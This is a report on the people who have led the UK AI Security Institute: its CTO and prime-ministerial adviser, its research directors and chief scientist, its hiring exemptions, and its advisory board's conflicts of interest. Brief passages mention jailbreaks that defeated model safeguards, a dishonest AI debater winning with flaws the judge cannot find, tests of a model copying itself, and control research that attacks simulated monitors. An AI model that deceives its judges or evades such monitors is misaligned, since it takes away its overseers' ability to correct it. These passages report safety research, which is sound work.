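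TIME wrote that she left OpenAI to become CTO, but she seems to have received the title several months after she arrived. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) called her a "safety protocols pioneer" in *AI Safety Institute* without giving her a title, though he named three of her colleagues as research directors. The AI Security Institute first announced her as CTO in May. She was probably already a senior leader there in February, since Hogarth listed her with the research directors as someone applicants would want to work with.

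### What the title covered

A technology company's CTO is usually in charge of the technology it builds or uses. But Leung had worked mostly in governance, and in February 2024 the institute was advertising separately for a head of engineering. *Jade Leung*, a speaker biography from the AI Summit London, describes her as leading AISI's technical work and team, focusing on testing the next generations of frontier models. When she left the post, the Cabinet Office credited her with helping to build the institute's technical research capability and programme of work.

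Leung's experience was useful for testing models for dangerous abilities. Testers first have to decide which harms to look for, how much help from a model would be serious, and what the company should do about a bad result. Leung had worked on similar questions at OpenAI, and GovAI lists *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* among her publications. The research directors and their teams could supply the expertise in machine learning. This division of labour is an inference from their backgrounds, since there is no public job description for the CTO.

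AISI published its first technical results in the week it announced Leung's appointment. In April 2024, its researchers had tested publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards, and their ability to act autonomously. They found that even basic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around those safeguards, worked. Leung now led a technical team of just over 30 people. Hogarth had said in February that he wanted to expand it to between 50 and 60 by the end of the year.

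At least on paper, Leung shared responsibility for it with Nate Burnikell, deputy director of the Research Unit. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes his job in almost the same way as hers. Burnikell was a career civil servant, so he may have handled staff and budgets while Leung worked with the scientists on the content of the research. He may also have taken over some of her work when she began spending part of her time in Downing Street, but his biography does not give the dates of his post. Official biographies also tend to give people generous credit for setting strategy, which could explain some of the overlap.

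In 2025 Leung also represented the institute on a trip to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year, The New York Times reported.

### The advisers before Leung

Each of the prime minister's AI advisers has had a different brief. Henry de Zoete, who advised Rishi Sunak, worked mainly on AI safety. He set up AISI, led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and was Britain's joint lead negotiator for the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *Henry De Zoete*. Trendall noted that his post was in the civil service. He left in July 2024, the month Sunak lost the general election.

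Keir Starmer, the next prime minister, wanted advice on economic growth. He had Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, write a plan for using AI to help the economy and public services, then made him AI Opportunities Adviser to help carry it out. Clifford's job included advising on how to expand the AI industry and get more businesses to use AI, according to *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*. Ministers appointed him directly and did not pay him, Feryal Clark told Parliament in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025).

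Clifford was also vice-chair of the External Advisory Board. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) dates his membership of AISI's board from 3 November 2023, the day after his work for the Bletchley summit ended. It lists the membership as continuing after he became adviser. His term as adviser was due to last until January 2026. In June 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI* (Nugent, 2025) reported that he was leaving for personal reasons, and he left at the end of July.

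| Adviser | Time in post | Main subject | Role at the taskforce or AISI while adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete | 2023 to July 2024 | AI safety, including the summits and the creation of AISI | No formal post on record |
| Matt Clifford | January to July 2025 | Growth of the AI industry and wider use of AI | Member of the advisory board |
| Jade Leung | August 2025 to September 2026 | Benefits and effects of advanced AI | Chief technology officer |

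Leung was the first of the three advisers known to have combined the post with a job inside the institute. The government announced her appointment on 15 August 2025. Her title no longer included "opportunities", and her brief covered preparing for the effects of "transformative AI" as well as gaining from it. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) still put growth first, introducing her as someone who would help Starmer unlock AI's benefits and mentioning safety or security only in the name of her institute.

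### A second route to the prime minister

As adviser, Leung reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). As CTO, she still worked under AISI's director. The adviser role let her raise matters with Starmer without going through the four people between them in the normal hierarchy.

The adviser role did not give Leung any more power over AISI's money or staff, but in practice the two jobs would have been difficult to keep separate. A conversation with Starmer about AI could easily turn to AISI's latest results or its needs. If he acted on her advice, AISI's director could receive an instruction from above that had started with a member of his own staff.

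Adam Beaumont was poorly placed to object. He was an interim director who had just arrived from GCHQ, while Leung, his CTO, had been at the institute for nearly two years and had access to the prime minister. He may equally have been glad of a colleague who knew what Downing Street wanted. Both points are inferences from the reporting lines. There is no public record of Leung bypassing Beaumont or of any disagreement between them.

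Hogarth had a similar direct line in 2023 but managed no staff, whereas Leung also led the technical team. This combination probably made her the most influential person at AISI in 2025 and 2026, although Beaumont was senior to her there.

Leung kept both roles when Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. Burnham's government abolished DSIT and the post of technology secretary, whose holder she had also reported to. It is unclear which minister, if any, replaced the technology secretary in her reporting line. In August de Zoete, who had also once been the prime minister's AI adviser, became AISI's director, and Leung worked under him for a few weeks.

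### Influence, time and conflicting aims

The best argument for the arrangement was speed. Leung told The New York Times in May 2026 that what kept her up at night was how quickly AI was moving compared with governments. An adviser who already knew AISI's test results could explain them to the prime minister without waiting for a briefing paper to pass through the department. AISI seems to have considered the connection an advantage, since its About page mentioned it when introducing her.

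The effect of this on AI safety is harder to show. When Leung left, Kanishka Narayan thanked her for building AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. The Cabinet Office also said she had supported work on national security, but gave no examples. No decision by Starmer is publicly linked to advice from her about AISI's findings, though such advice would normally be confidential.

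Her job as adviser took time away from AISI. The government said in 2025 that she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute, without giving proportions, but in 2026 the Cabinet Office called both posts "full-time roles". She could hardly have done both full time, and an equal split would have left AISI with a half-time CTO. Transformer noted in autumn 2025 that the institute was "no longer her sole focus" when it also had a new director, a new secretary of state and a new junior minister.

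Her two jobs may also have conflicted. AISI looks for faults in AI companies' models and depends on those companies for access, while a government that wants growth tries to persuade some of them to invest in Britain. Someone responsible for both might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result while ministers were negotiating with the company, or might treat the company leniently without meaning to. No published account of her appointment mentioned this possible conflict, and there is no evidence that it affected a test.

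The available evidence suggests otherwise. AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and in spring 2026 its staff got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours, The New York Times reported. This is only partly reassuring, because AISI keeps much of its research private.

Ilott and the technology secretary also had both responsibilities. Someone in government has to weigh growth against safety, and a senior official or minister is the natural person to do it. But Leung was much closer to the tests. If she softened a finding before it reached her superiors, they might never know there was a trade-off to consider.

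### Vice-chair

On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would give up both posts at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". She would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. She would also take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

The Cabinet Office did not state Leung's hours, pay, length of term or reporting line as vice-chair. It described her work in both new roles as strategic advice on AI safety and security. AISI's chair does not manage staff, so its vice-chair presumably does not either. If so, Leung has given up her authority over the technical team as well as her direct access to the prime minister. She is still connected to people who have both, including de Zoete at AISI and Ilott at the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce.

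Leung's new brief does not include economic growth, which removes most of the conflict between her old jobs. The purpose of the vice-chair post is less clear, and AISI itself has no earlier vice-chair on record. Leung may sometimes have to act as chair, since Hogarth's appointment is uncertain. The post may also be a way to keep her advice available after she stopped working full time.

### Two vacancies

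There was no public sign of a successor in either of her old jobs by early December 2026. The Cabinet Office had promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course". A month later Burnham was still looking for one, according to a Guardian report cited in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). The new adviser would help the government prepare for AI's effects on jobs, especially new graduates' jobs, and advise on frontier AI and the use of AI in public services.

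The Guardian described the post as part of Downing Street's policy unit and did not mention a role at AISI. Burnham could give the job to someone from the institute, but the emphasis on employment makes that less likely than it was in 2025. The adviser may also have to work through the head of the policy unit, whereas Leung reported directly to the prime minister.

The government has made no similar promise about the CTO. AISI may not intend to replace Leung, since the Chief Research Officer it advertised for in June would take on much of the same work. But AISI advertised that job three months before Leung's departure was announced, so it may originally have planned to have both roles.

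## The chief scientist and the research directors

AISI's first two directors came from Downing Street and GCHQ, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer (CTO), had worked mostly in AI governance. Much of the institute's expertise in machine learning came from its research directors and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Some of these scientists were academics who kept their university jobs, and two of the earliest left within about six months.

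| Scientist | Came from | Job kept elsewhere | Main work | Time at the taskforce or AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Associate professor | Research director; no record of which teams | September 2023 to some time after May 2024 |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Assistant professor | Planning the first research programme | About six months, ending by February 2024 |
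| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Apparently still chief executive | Safety infrastructure and social harms | October 2023 to February 2024 at the latest |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | Professor | Effects of AI on society | January 2024 to at least spring 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | None on record | Safety cases, then alignment | April 2024 to mid-2026 |

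### The first recruits

The taskforce announced its first two academics, Gal and Krueger, in September 2023, eight weeks before the Bletchley summit. Gal, the first research director, headed the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group. Krueger's group at Cambridge studied alignment and deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models.

The AI Security Institute's *First Progress Report* later said that it had "recruited top professors from Cambridge and Oxford". That was a little generous, since Gal was an associate professor and Krueger an assistant professor, and Computer Weekly described Krueger's role as consultative. But borrowing academics was a sensible way to start quickly, because they did not have to resign from their posts and already knew how to run a research group. At the summit, the taskforce's researchers gave short demonstrations of the risks of misuse,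 harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. It is unclear which of these Gal or Krueger worked on.

Chowdhury joined in October to work on safety infrastructure and on tests of AI's effects on society. She ran Humane Intelligence, which she had co-founded, and had previously led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, she had also led that year's largest public red-teaming event for generative AI, where participants deliberately tried to make AI systems misbehave.

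By February 2024 Chowdhury was leaving. Hogarth wrote that they had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so she could concentrate on her other projects. In the same report he announced that Krueger was returning to academic work and AI safety advocacy. Krueger had come to help plan the research before the summit, so his departure was no surprise. Chowdhury's departure left the work on social harms without its announced leader after about three months, and Hogarth brought in Summerfield to lead it.

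Nitarshan Rajkumar was the department's first frontier AI researcher and a policy adviser to Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary. He helped Hogarth with the first round of hiring in the summer of 2023 but was never a research director. He left the civil service in August 2024, a month after the change of government. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) credited him with a leading part in both the summit and the institute. Rajkumar said he had also helped create the AI Research Resource, Britain's publicly funded computing for AI research.

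### The research directors of 2024

Hogarth announced on 5 February 2024 that Irving and Summerfield were joining Gal as research directors, bringing the total to three. He seemed proudest of recruiting Irving. In July 2023, someone the taskforce was trying to hire had told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people, but perhaps never anyone like Irving.

Summerfield was professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and had worked with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. His college, Wadham, had already announced his appointment in January in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). His Oxford group studies how people learn and make decisions, and uses neural networks both as models of human thinking and as tools to help people cooperate.

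This experience was useful for studying AI's effects on society, which are partly psychological. In early 2024 the institute planned to measure how talking to AI systems affected people and what they used the systems for at home and at work. A later team, Human Influence, studies whether AI could sway people's views or reduce their autonomy. That is close to Summerfield's field, but AISI has not said publicly whether he led the team.

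Summerfield kept his professorship while working at AISI. The University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* page lists both posts, and the podcast unSILOed's *Episode 637* (2026) introduced him with both titles in April. The AI Security Institute's *About* page also named him as a research director in the first half of 2026. There has been no announcement that he has left.

Gal's departure is harder to date. The AI Security Institute (AISI) named him as a research director in May 2024, but he was missing from its list of leaders two years later. He was still working with its researchers in August 2025, when his Oxford college, Christ Church, reported a joint study in *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025). Gal was the senior author, and the other researchers came from Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They removed potentially harmful knowledge from the data used to train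 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The resulting models resisted later attempts to add it.

Neither man's hours at AISI are public. By 2025 the institute wanted new research directors in its London office at least three days a week. That schedule would be hard to combine with a full university job, though the institute was willing to consider secondments.

### Irving's route into government

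Irving had co-led a team at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove theorems. He then led OpenAI's Reflection Team, which worked on the safety of advanced AI, and later led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team.

He is best known for an alignment method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which is right. The judge may not be able to answer the question alone, but each system has a reason to point out mistakes in the other's argument.

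Irving has also been open about the method's problems. He told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, about experiments by Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI. Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win by giving an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, then asking why the opponent had not pointed out a flaw if there was one. Irving said researchers still had no good solution.

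Irving accepted the AISI job in December 2023 and started in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, an article on the institute's website, he wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that commercial pressure pushed companies to put speed ahead of caution. He thought governments could help companies coordinate. He also thought he would have more influence at AISI than in a company's safety team, because so few senior researchers worked on technical questions close to policy. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice.

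Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside an AI company can speed up AI development. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but he had found this argument uncomfortable to live with day to day.

### Safety cases and alignment

While deciding whether to join AISI, Irving asked what he would do there if others were already covering evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. Safety cases soon took up most of his time.

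A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A test might show that a model failed to copy itself to another computer. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why this result, together with other evidence, means that people can keep control of the model in real-world use. The argument changes as models improve. For a weak model, it may be enough to show that it could not cause severe harm. For a stronger one, the developer needs evidence that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model would not try to cause it. Irving's research covered all of these arguments.

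He and his colleagues started a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived, and later split it into several teams. He explained the split in Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote shortly before he left. His argument was that the work changes as a risk moves from something already present to something that may never appear:

- **Misuse of biology.** Developers agree on the details of the threat and have built safeguards against it, so AISI's researchers can concentrate on breaking them.
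- **Loss of control.** Experts disagree about how likely this is and how it would happen. When AISI began studying control, no developer had any protections in place. Its researchers had to simulate defences themselves and then attack them, with one team playing each side. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that check what their AI systems do.
- **Alignment.** Irving called this "subtler still".

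Irving did not list the new teams or say when he and his colleagues created them. Control was a separate team by August 2025, when AISI advertised for someone to lead it.

His own work became broader. At first, by his estimate, about 80% of his technical advice was on the narrow subject of safety cases, and the other 20% ranged from statistics to how quickly AI might advance. By the end, about 20% was on alignment, and he divided the rest among most of AISI's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risks. These percentages exclude his policy advice.

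The change fits his promotion from research director to chief scientist, which AISI does not seem to have announced. In May 2024 it still called him a research director. The introduction to his article about joining calls him chief scientist but uses the institute's old name, AI Safety Institute, so he was probably promoted before the name changed in February 2025.

In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to check the technical details in the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at the summit in May 2024. He then went to Seoul with the British delegation. He wrote that he had seen many cases where technical research shaped important policy decisions. Much of this happened behind the scenes, according to Irving, so outsiders can't verify most of it.

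It is unclear how much Irving could decide as chief scientist. He mostly describes giving advice, but when 80,000 Hours introduced him as someone who had been advising the government, he objected that he had been part of it. Starting a new team also takes staff and money as well as advice. Irving wrote that "we" started it, so he may have proposed the team and left the director to approve it.

### What a research director decides

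AISI set out the research director's powers most clearly in an August 2025 job advertisement. According to a copy on Job Search Place, the successful candidate would lead a team of 10 to 30 people and set its vision, research plans, standards, and strategy for hiring and developing staff. The technical team had about 100 people at the time. Three research directors with teams of this size would together have led 30 to 90 of them.

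These powers are substantial. The research director for Safeguards, for example, could presumably decide which companies' protections to attack first, how much evidence the team needs before reporting a weakness, and whether to hire a biologist or a programmer next.

Research directors would share in decisions about the whole institute, working with Irving, the chief scientist, and Leung, the CTO, to decide which research questions mattered most. *Nate Burnikell* also credits Burnikell with setting research strategy, but the advertisement did not mention him, explain who would decide if the scientists disagreed, or give research directors their own budget. A research director who wanted to double the size of a team would probably have needed support from the other scientists and then approval from AISI's director.

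The job also involved dealing with AI companies, allied governments and national security officials. Candidates needed a record of leading successful research teams, in a company or a university, and typically at least five years of machine learning research. The minimum commitment was 12 months.

### Hiring outside the usual rules

The British civil service normally pays people by grade and must by law appoint them on merit after a fair and open competition. Both rules make it harder to recruit someone who already has an offer from an AI company.

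In 2025 AISI was willing to consider paying a research director more than its usual maximum of £145,000, according to the copy of the job advertisement on Tech Nation. The post was outside the pay framework for the government's digital and data specialists. Technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", according to the institute's *Careers* page. The institute calculates its 28.97% pension contribution on the base salary alone, so the allowance increases someone's pay but apparently not their pension.

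This still did not match what AI companies offered. In 2023, Hogarth said the taskforce could compete on its mission instead. Irving's account of why he joined suggests that the mission attracted at least some people. The AI Security Institute's later *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000.

The competition rule took longer to deal with. In 2024 AISI approached the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that ensures appointments are fair. The experts AISI wanted were used to starting a new job within about a week of applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

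The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that AISI had to be set up quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed. The Commission agreed to test "Class Approvals", a new system that let AISI recruit a small number of people without a full competition for every job, as long as the type of job and the recruitment method met agreed conditions. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.

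The Commission monitored the results, then expanded the pilot and increased the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since allowed other organisations to use the same approach. In almost all cases, people of any nationality can also apply for AISI's technical jobs, while applicants for its other jobs have to meet the civil service's nationality rules.

Open competition exists partly to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends. This is a real risk in frontier AI safety, a small field where many senior people have worked together. The interviews and monitoring should help, but the Commission didn't say how many people AISI had hired this way. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (civil service director) and above, and most of AISI's researchers are probably below that level. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praised AISI for bringing top technical talent into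 government, but the evidence they linked to was the Commission's own article.

The system probably came too late to help recruit Irving, who had accepted his job before 2024, or Summerfield, whose college announced his appointment in January 2024. It is more likely to have helped recruit the many researchers who joined later.

Exceptions also give the government access to specialists only for a fixed period, so AISI could expect to replace its scientists fairly often while career officials stayed. Burnikell was head of safety at the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, was still at AISI in November 2026, and had stayed longer than any of the scientists who had left.

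### Irving leaves for Sequent

In spring 2026 Irving announced that he would soon leave AISI for family reasons and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start an alignment research non-profit. He called AISI his favourite job to date. He also wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased because the institute's good results had earned it more freedom.

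When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that the best technical safety work needed an AI company's models and computing power, and that he was giving it up to advise on policy. After two years at AISI, he thought he had been wrong. He wrote that safety teams at AI companies tended to pursue a narrow range of ideas, which left more for independent researchers to do than he had realised.

His new organisation, originally called Sequent, is now called Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch on 15 June. Resolution brought together researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. Its founders want stronger reasons to believe that a superintelligent AI would be safe before anyone trains one. They plan to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to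 have AI do much of the research.

The number of people who left AISI for Resolution is not public. In its launch announcement, Resolution named three founders from the institute: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. It said "more researchers" from the Alignment Team were joining them, which suggests a total of at least five.

Losing Irving and at least four people from one specialist team was probably a serious setback for AISI's work on alignment. The team had also run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme of research grants. The team stayed open, and in October 2026 AISI's job board listed a vacancy in the Alignment team for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents.

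AISI has not published the date Irving left. He was still using his AISI title when the new organisation launched, so he may have stayed into the summer. When he announced his departure, he said he would keep advising the institute, but the terms of that role are not public either. In 2023 the taskforce promised that its appointees would follow the government's rules on jobs taken after leaving, but it is unclear whether officials placed any conditions on his move.

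He can now speak more freely. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the right time to slow down AI development was "now", or even some time ago. A serving civil servant could hardly have said this in public without ministers' agreement.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a $108 million grant from the philanthropic funder, with another $52 million if Resolution meets conditions on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed $108 million is more than AISI's annual budget, though Resolution may spend it over a longer period. Resolution plans to have between 40 and 80 staff within two years and to pay well above normal rates for non-profits and universities.

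This makes Resolution a competitor for the people AISI needs. It is looking for its own research directors, who will have considerable freedom over their research and hiring and will report to Irving. Resolution's founders admitted they might add to the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere. Irving had offered to help AISI recruit and invited experienced research leaders to "come and do my job".

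## The expert and national-security advisory board

The External Advisory Board let AISI consult people who would not have applied for a job there, such as the head of an intelligence agency. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced the board's first seven members on 7 September 2023 and said it would announce others in due course. No later additions are on the public record.

| Member | Position in September 2023 | What they brought | Later record |
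|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute | Pioneering work on deep learning, which won him a share of the 2018 Turing Award | AISI still named him in the first half of 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Research on alignment, including at OpenAI | Joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024 |
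| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security | 18 years in the civil service, including work on online harms and crime | AISI named him in May 2024 |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ | Experience of countering terrorists, cybercriminals and hostile states | AISI named her in May 2024 |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security | Scientific advice and experience as a technology investor | Record silent |
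| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and former chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners | Knowledge of how doctors and patients might use AI | Record silent |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | The prime minister's joint representative for the Bletchley summit | A link to the summit and to technology start-ups | DSIT listed his membership as ongoing in February 2025 |

### Scientists and spies

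The taskforce put AI researchers and security officials on the same board because some of the risks it studied involved national security. A model good at writing software might help someone attack a computer network, and one good at biology might help someone make a weapon.

Clifford told MPs that companies did not know enough about the most extreme threats to test for them properly (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan wrote that such tests could also get private companies into legal trouble (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023).

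If a chatbot correctly answers a question about growing a dangerous bacterium, Bengio or Christiano could judge whether the model understood the subject or had memorised a textbook, and whether a better prompt would get more out of it. They would not necessarily know whether real attackers found this step difficult, but someone with access to secret intelligence might.

The officials could also help the taskforce get things done. It needed help from agencies it did not control, and Keast-Butler could tell her own staff to provide it. Collins worked on security policy across government. Van Someren had been an entrepreneur and invested in technology start-ups before becoming a government scientist, so he could probably talk to people in both technology and government. There is no public account of what any of them told the institute, so these are inferences from their jobs.

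The government has not said whether Bengio and Christiano had security clearance. If they did not, the officials could not have shared classified details with them, and the most useful discussions may have taken place outside full board meetings.

Stokes-Lampard was there because the taskforce also wanted someone who could talk about the use of AI in everyday life, and as a practising doctor she could see how chatbots might affect diagnosis. Two months later, the taskforce's work on public services moved elsewhere in DSIT, which left less for her to advise on. None of the seven was a specialist in discrimination or AI's other effects on society, even though the new institute planned to test for them.

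Donelan told Parliament that Clifford would be vice-chair so that the taskforce's work fitted with preparations for the summit, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). After the summit, an MP asked Clifford why he was not going to work for the new institute. He replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders" but would support the institute in whatever way it asked. He stayed on the board, so he presumably did not expect that role to take much of his time.

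### Advice without oversight

In the same statement, Donelan said the seven advisers would "guide and shape" the taskforce's work. But the board was outside the chain of command from the taskforce's civil servants to the permanent secretary.

The board did not gain a governing role when the taskforce became an institute. Camrose (2024) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2024 answer to a House of Lords question, that the institute reported directly to the Technology Secretary. No public document gives the board power to approve a research plan, choose a director or publish its own criticism. The board might have had great influence over Hogarth and Ilott, but they were free to ignore its advice.

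These members would also have been a strange choice for an oversight board, since three of the seven were serving officials. Clifford was working for the prime minister and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another public body within DSIT's remit.

GCHQ had a particular interest in the institute's success because the two work together on cybersecurity, so Keast-Butler was advising one of her own agency's partners. That was useful if AISI needed information about hackers, but it made her the wrong person to hear any concern from its researchers that GCHQ had too much influence over their work.

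Christiano had a similar problem. The taskforce announced his appointment on the same day as a partnership with ARC Evals, part of the organisation he had co-founded. He would have had an obvious stake in any board discussion about which outside groups should test models.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), based on an investigation by the non-profit The Citizens, examined other possible conflicts of interest. It reported that two of DeepMind's co-founders had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, and that Google had given Mila $10 million in grants since 2016. DSIT did not answer when asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which he left in 2021.

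Some of this evidence is weak. Google's money went to a large research institute, not to Bengio personally. The article also treated Christiano's support for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds a lot of research on AI risk, as a cause for concern. Supporting the movement may affect someone's advice, but it is not a financial interest. The question about OpenAI was better, because DSIT made Hogarth give up his shares in Anthropic and the public had good reason to ask whether it had applied the same standard to his advisers.

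### What is public

The government has published the names of the first seven members and a general description of the board's purpose. No terms of reference, meeting dates, minutes or recommendations are public, and it is unclear how long members were meant to serve.

Clifford is the only one of the seven board members whose declaration of financial interests to DSIT is public. Munby told the Lords committee in October 2023 that all the taskforce's appointments followed DSIT's normal rules on conflicts of interest. The Independent reported that DSIT had chosen the board after "robust due diligence".

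Even that took a freedom-of-information request. Because Clifford owned shares in the AI company Faculty, someone asked DSIT in September 2024 for his declaration of interests for AISI and a separate one for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which he had just finished reviewing for the government. DSIT's reply, *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024), pointed to a single declaration published the same day. DSIT withheld the value of his shares.

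By February 2025, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* listed about 40 direct investments. DSIT had also set conditions for his new job as the prime minister's adviser. He could not make new investments in AI companies, had to stay out of all public procurement decisions and agreed to sell his shares in Faculty. DSIT listed no conditions for his work on AISI's board, which he had joined more than a year earlier, and told him it did not expect the two roles to conflict.

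The list also left out several AI businesses, including a £40 million investment fund run by the advisory firm Hakluyt, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer AI advisor has financial interests in almost 500 tech firms*. The publication obtained a fuller list through another freedom-of-information request. Many of the holdings were probably small stakes held through funds, but some of the companies could have gained from knowing what AISI planned to test.

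Clifford also had business links to Hogarth. He owned shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired, and had invested in Plural Platform, a fund apparently run by Hogarth's firm. There is no sign that these links affected AISI, but they meant that Clifford, as vice-chair, was not well placed to challenge Hogarth as chair.

### More open boards

Security is a good reason to keep some of the board's discussions private, but it does not explain why the public cannot see the board's terms of reference. The Ministry of Defence publishes the terms of reference, membership and minutes of its AI ethics panel, which advises on military uses of AI. It also says that the panel cannot make decisions. The Government Digital Service names the members of its panel on responsible AI, who include the founder of the parenting website Mumsnet.

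DSIT had a more open advisory board until the week it announced this one. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), a government unit that worked on responsible uses of data and AI, held its last advisory board meeting on 5 September 2023 and closed the board four days later. It published minutes naming the attendees, including Rumman Chowdhury, who joined the taskforce the following month.

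The members of that board had gone through the standard public appointments process, according to The Record. One of them said officials now planned to consult individual experts from a pool when they needed advice on a project. DSIT was making a similar change with the AI Council. After its members' terms ended, Scully (2023) told Parliament in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* that the department would set up a wider group of expert advisers.

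A pool of advisers lets officials choose someone who knows the exact subject. But officials also decide when and whom to ask, so they may stop consulting an adviser who keeps raising an unwelcome problem. AISI's board has named members, which should make that harder. Without a public record of its meetings, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the board works differently from a pool. AISI could publish the board's meeting dates and a one-page description of its role without revealing secrets.

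### Bengio's other panel

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of scientific research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to produce the report, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. An international Expert Advisory Panel advises him. The panel is easy to confuse with AISI's board, partly because the taskforce originally called its own board an "expert advisory board".

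Bengio gives advice as a member of AISI's board and receives it from the international panel. DSIT planned for the panel to consist of representatives of the countries at the summit, while AISI provided the staff who supported the chair. The government has published the panel's procedures, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025.

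AISI's board helped make this possible, which is its clearest known effect. Emran Mian, then a director general in DSIT, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio".

Before the summit, Bengio and Christiano also commented on a UK government discussion paper. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) lists them among its eight reviewers and includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the reviewers' views. They seem to have acted as individual experts, since none of the other board members took part.

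### Who is still on the board?

Since the board moved from the taskforce to AISI, the institute has named fewer of the board's members. In May 2024 Hogarth thanked the whole board but named only Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins. By the first half of 2026 the institute named only Bengio and described the members as "national security and machine learning leaders". Both times AISI was giving examples, so this doesn't prove that anyone had left.

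Christiano is the board member most likely to have left. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* did not mention his role in Britain. Advising a foreign government while working for his own would have been awkward, and he could still help AISI without being on its board because the American and British institutes had just agreed to work closely together.

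In September 2026, Christiano took on a role that would create a more serious conflict when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. He remained a senior adviser at the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but agreed to stay out of its model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. AISI also tests OpenAI's models, so he would need similar restrictions if he were still on its advisory board. AISI has not said whether he is.

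Clifford's position is also uncertain. DSIT dates his membership from two months after the taskforce announced him as vice-chair, which may reflect the board's move to the new institute. In one place DSIT calls him vice-chair of the institute rather than of its board, probably as shorthand. If DSIT meant it literally, Jade Leung was not AISI's first vice-chair.

There is no record of Clifford leaving the board when he stepped down as the prime minister's adviser in July 2025. That December, Murray still listed him among DSIT's current ministerial appointments, under a title connected with the prime minister, though the list may have been out of date.

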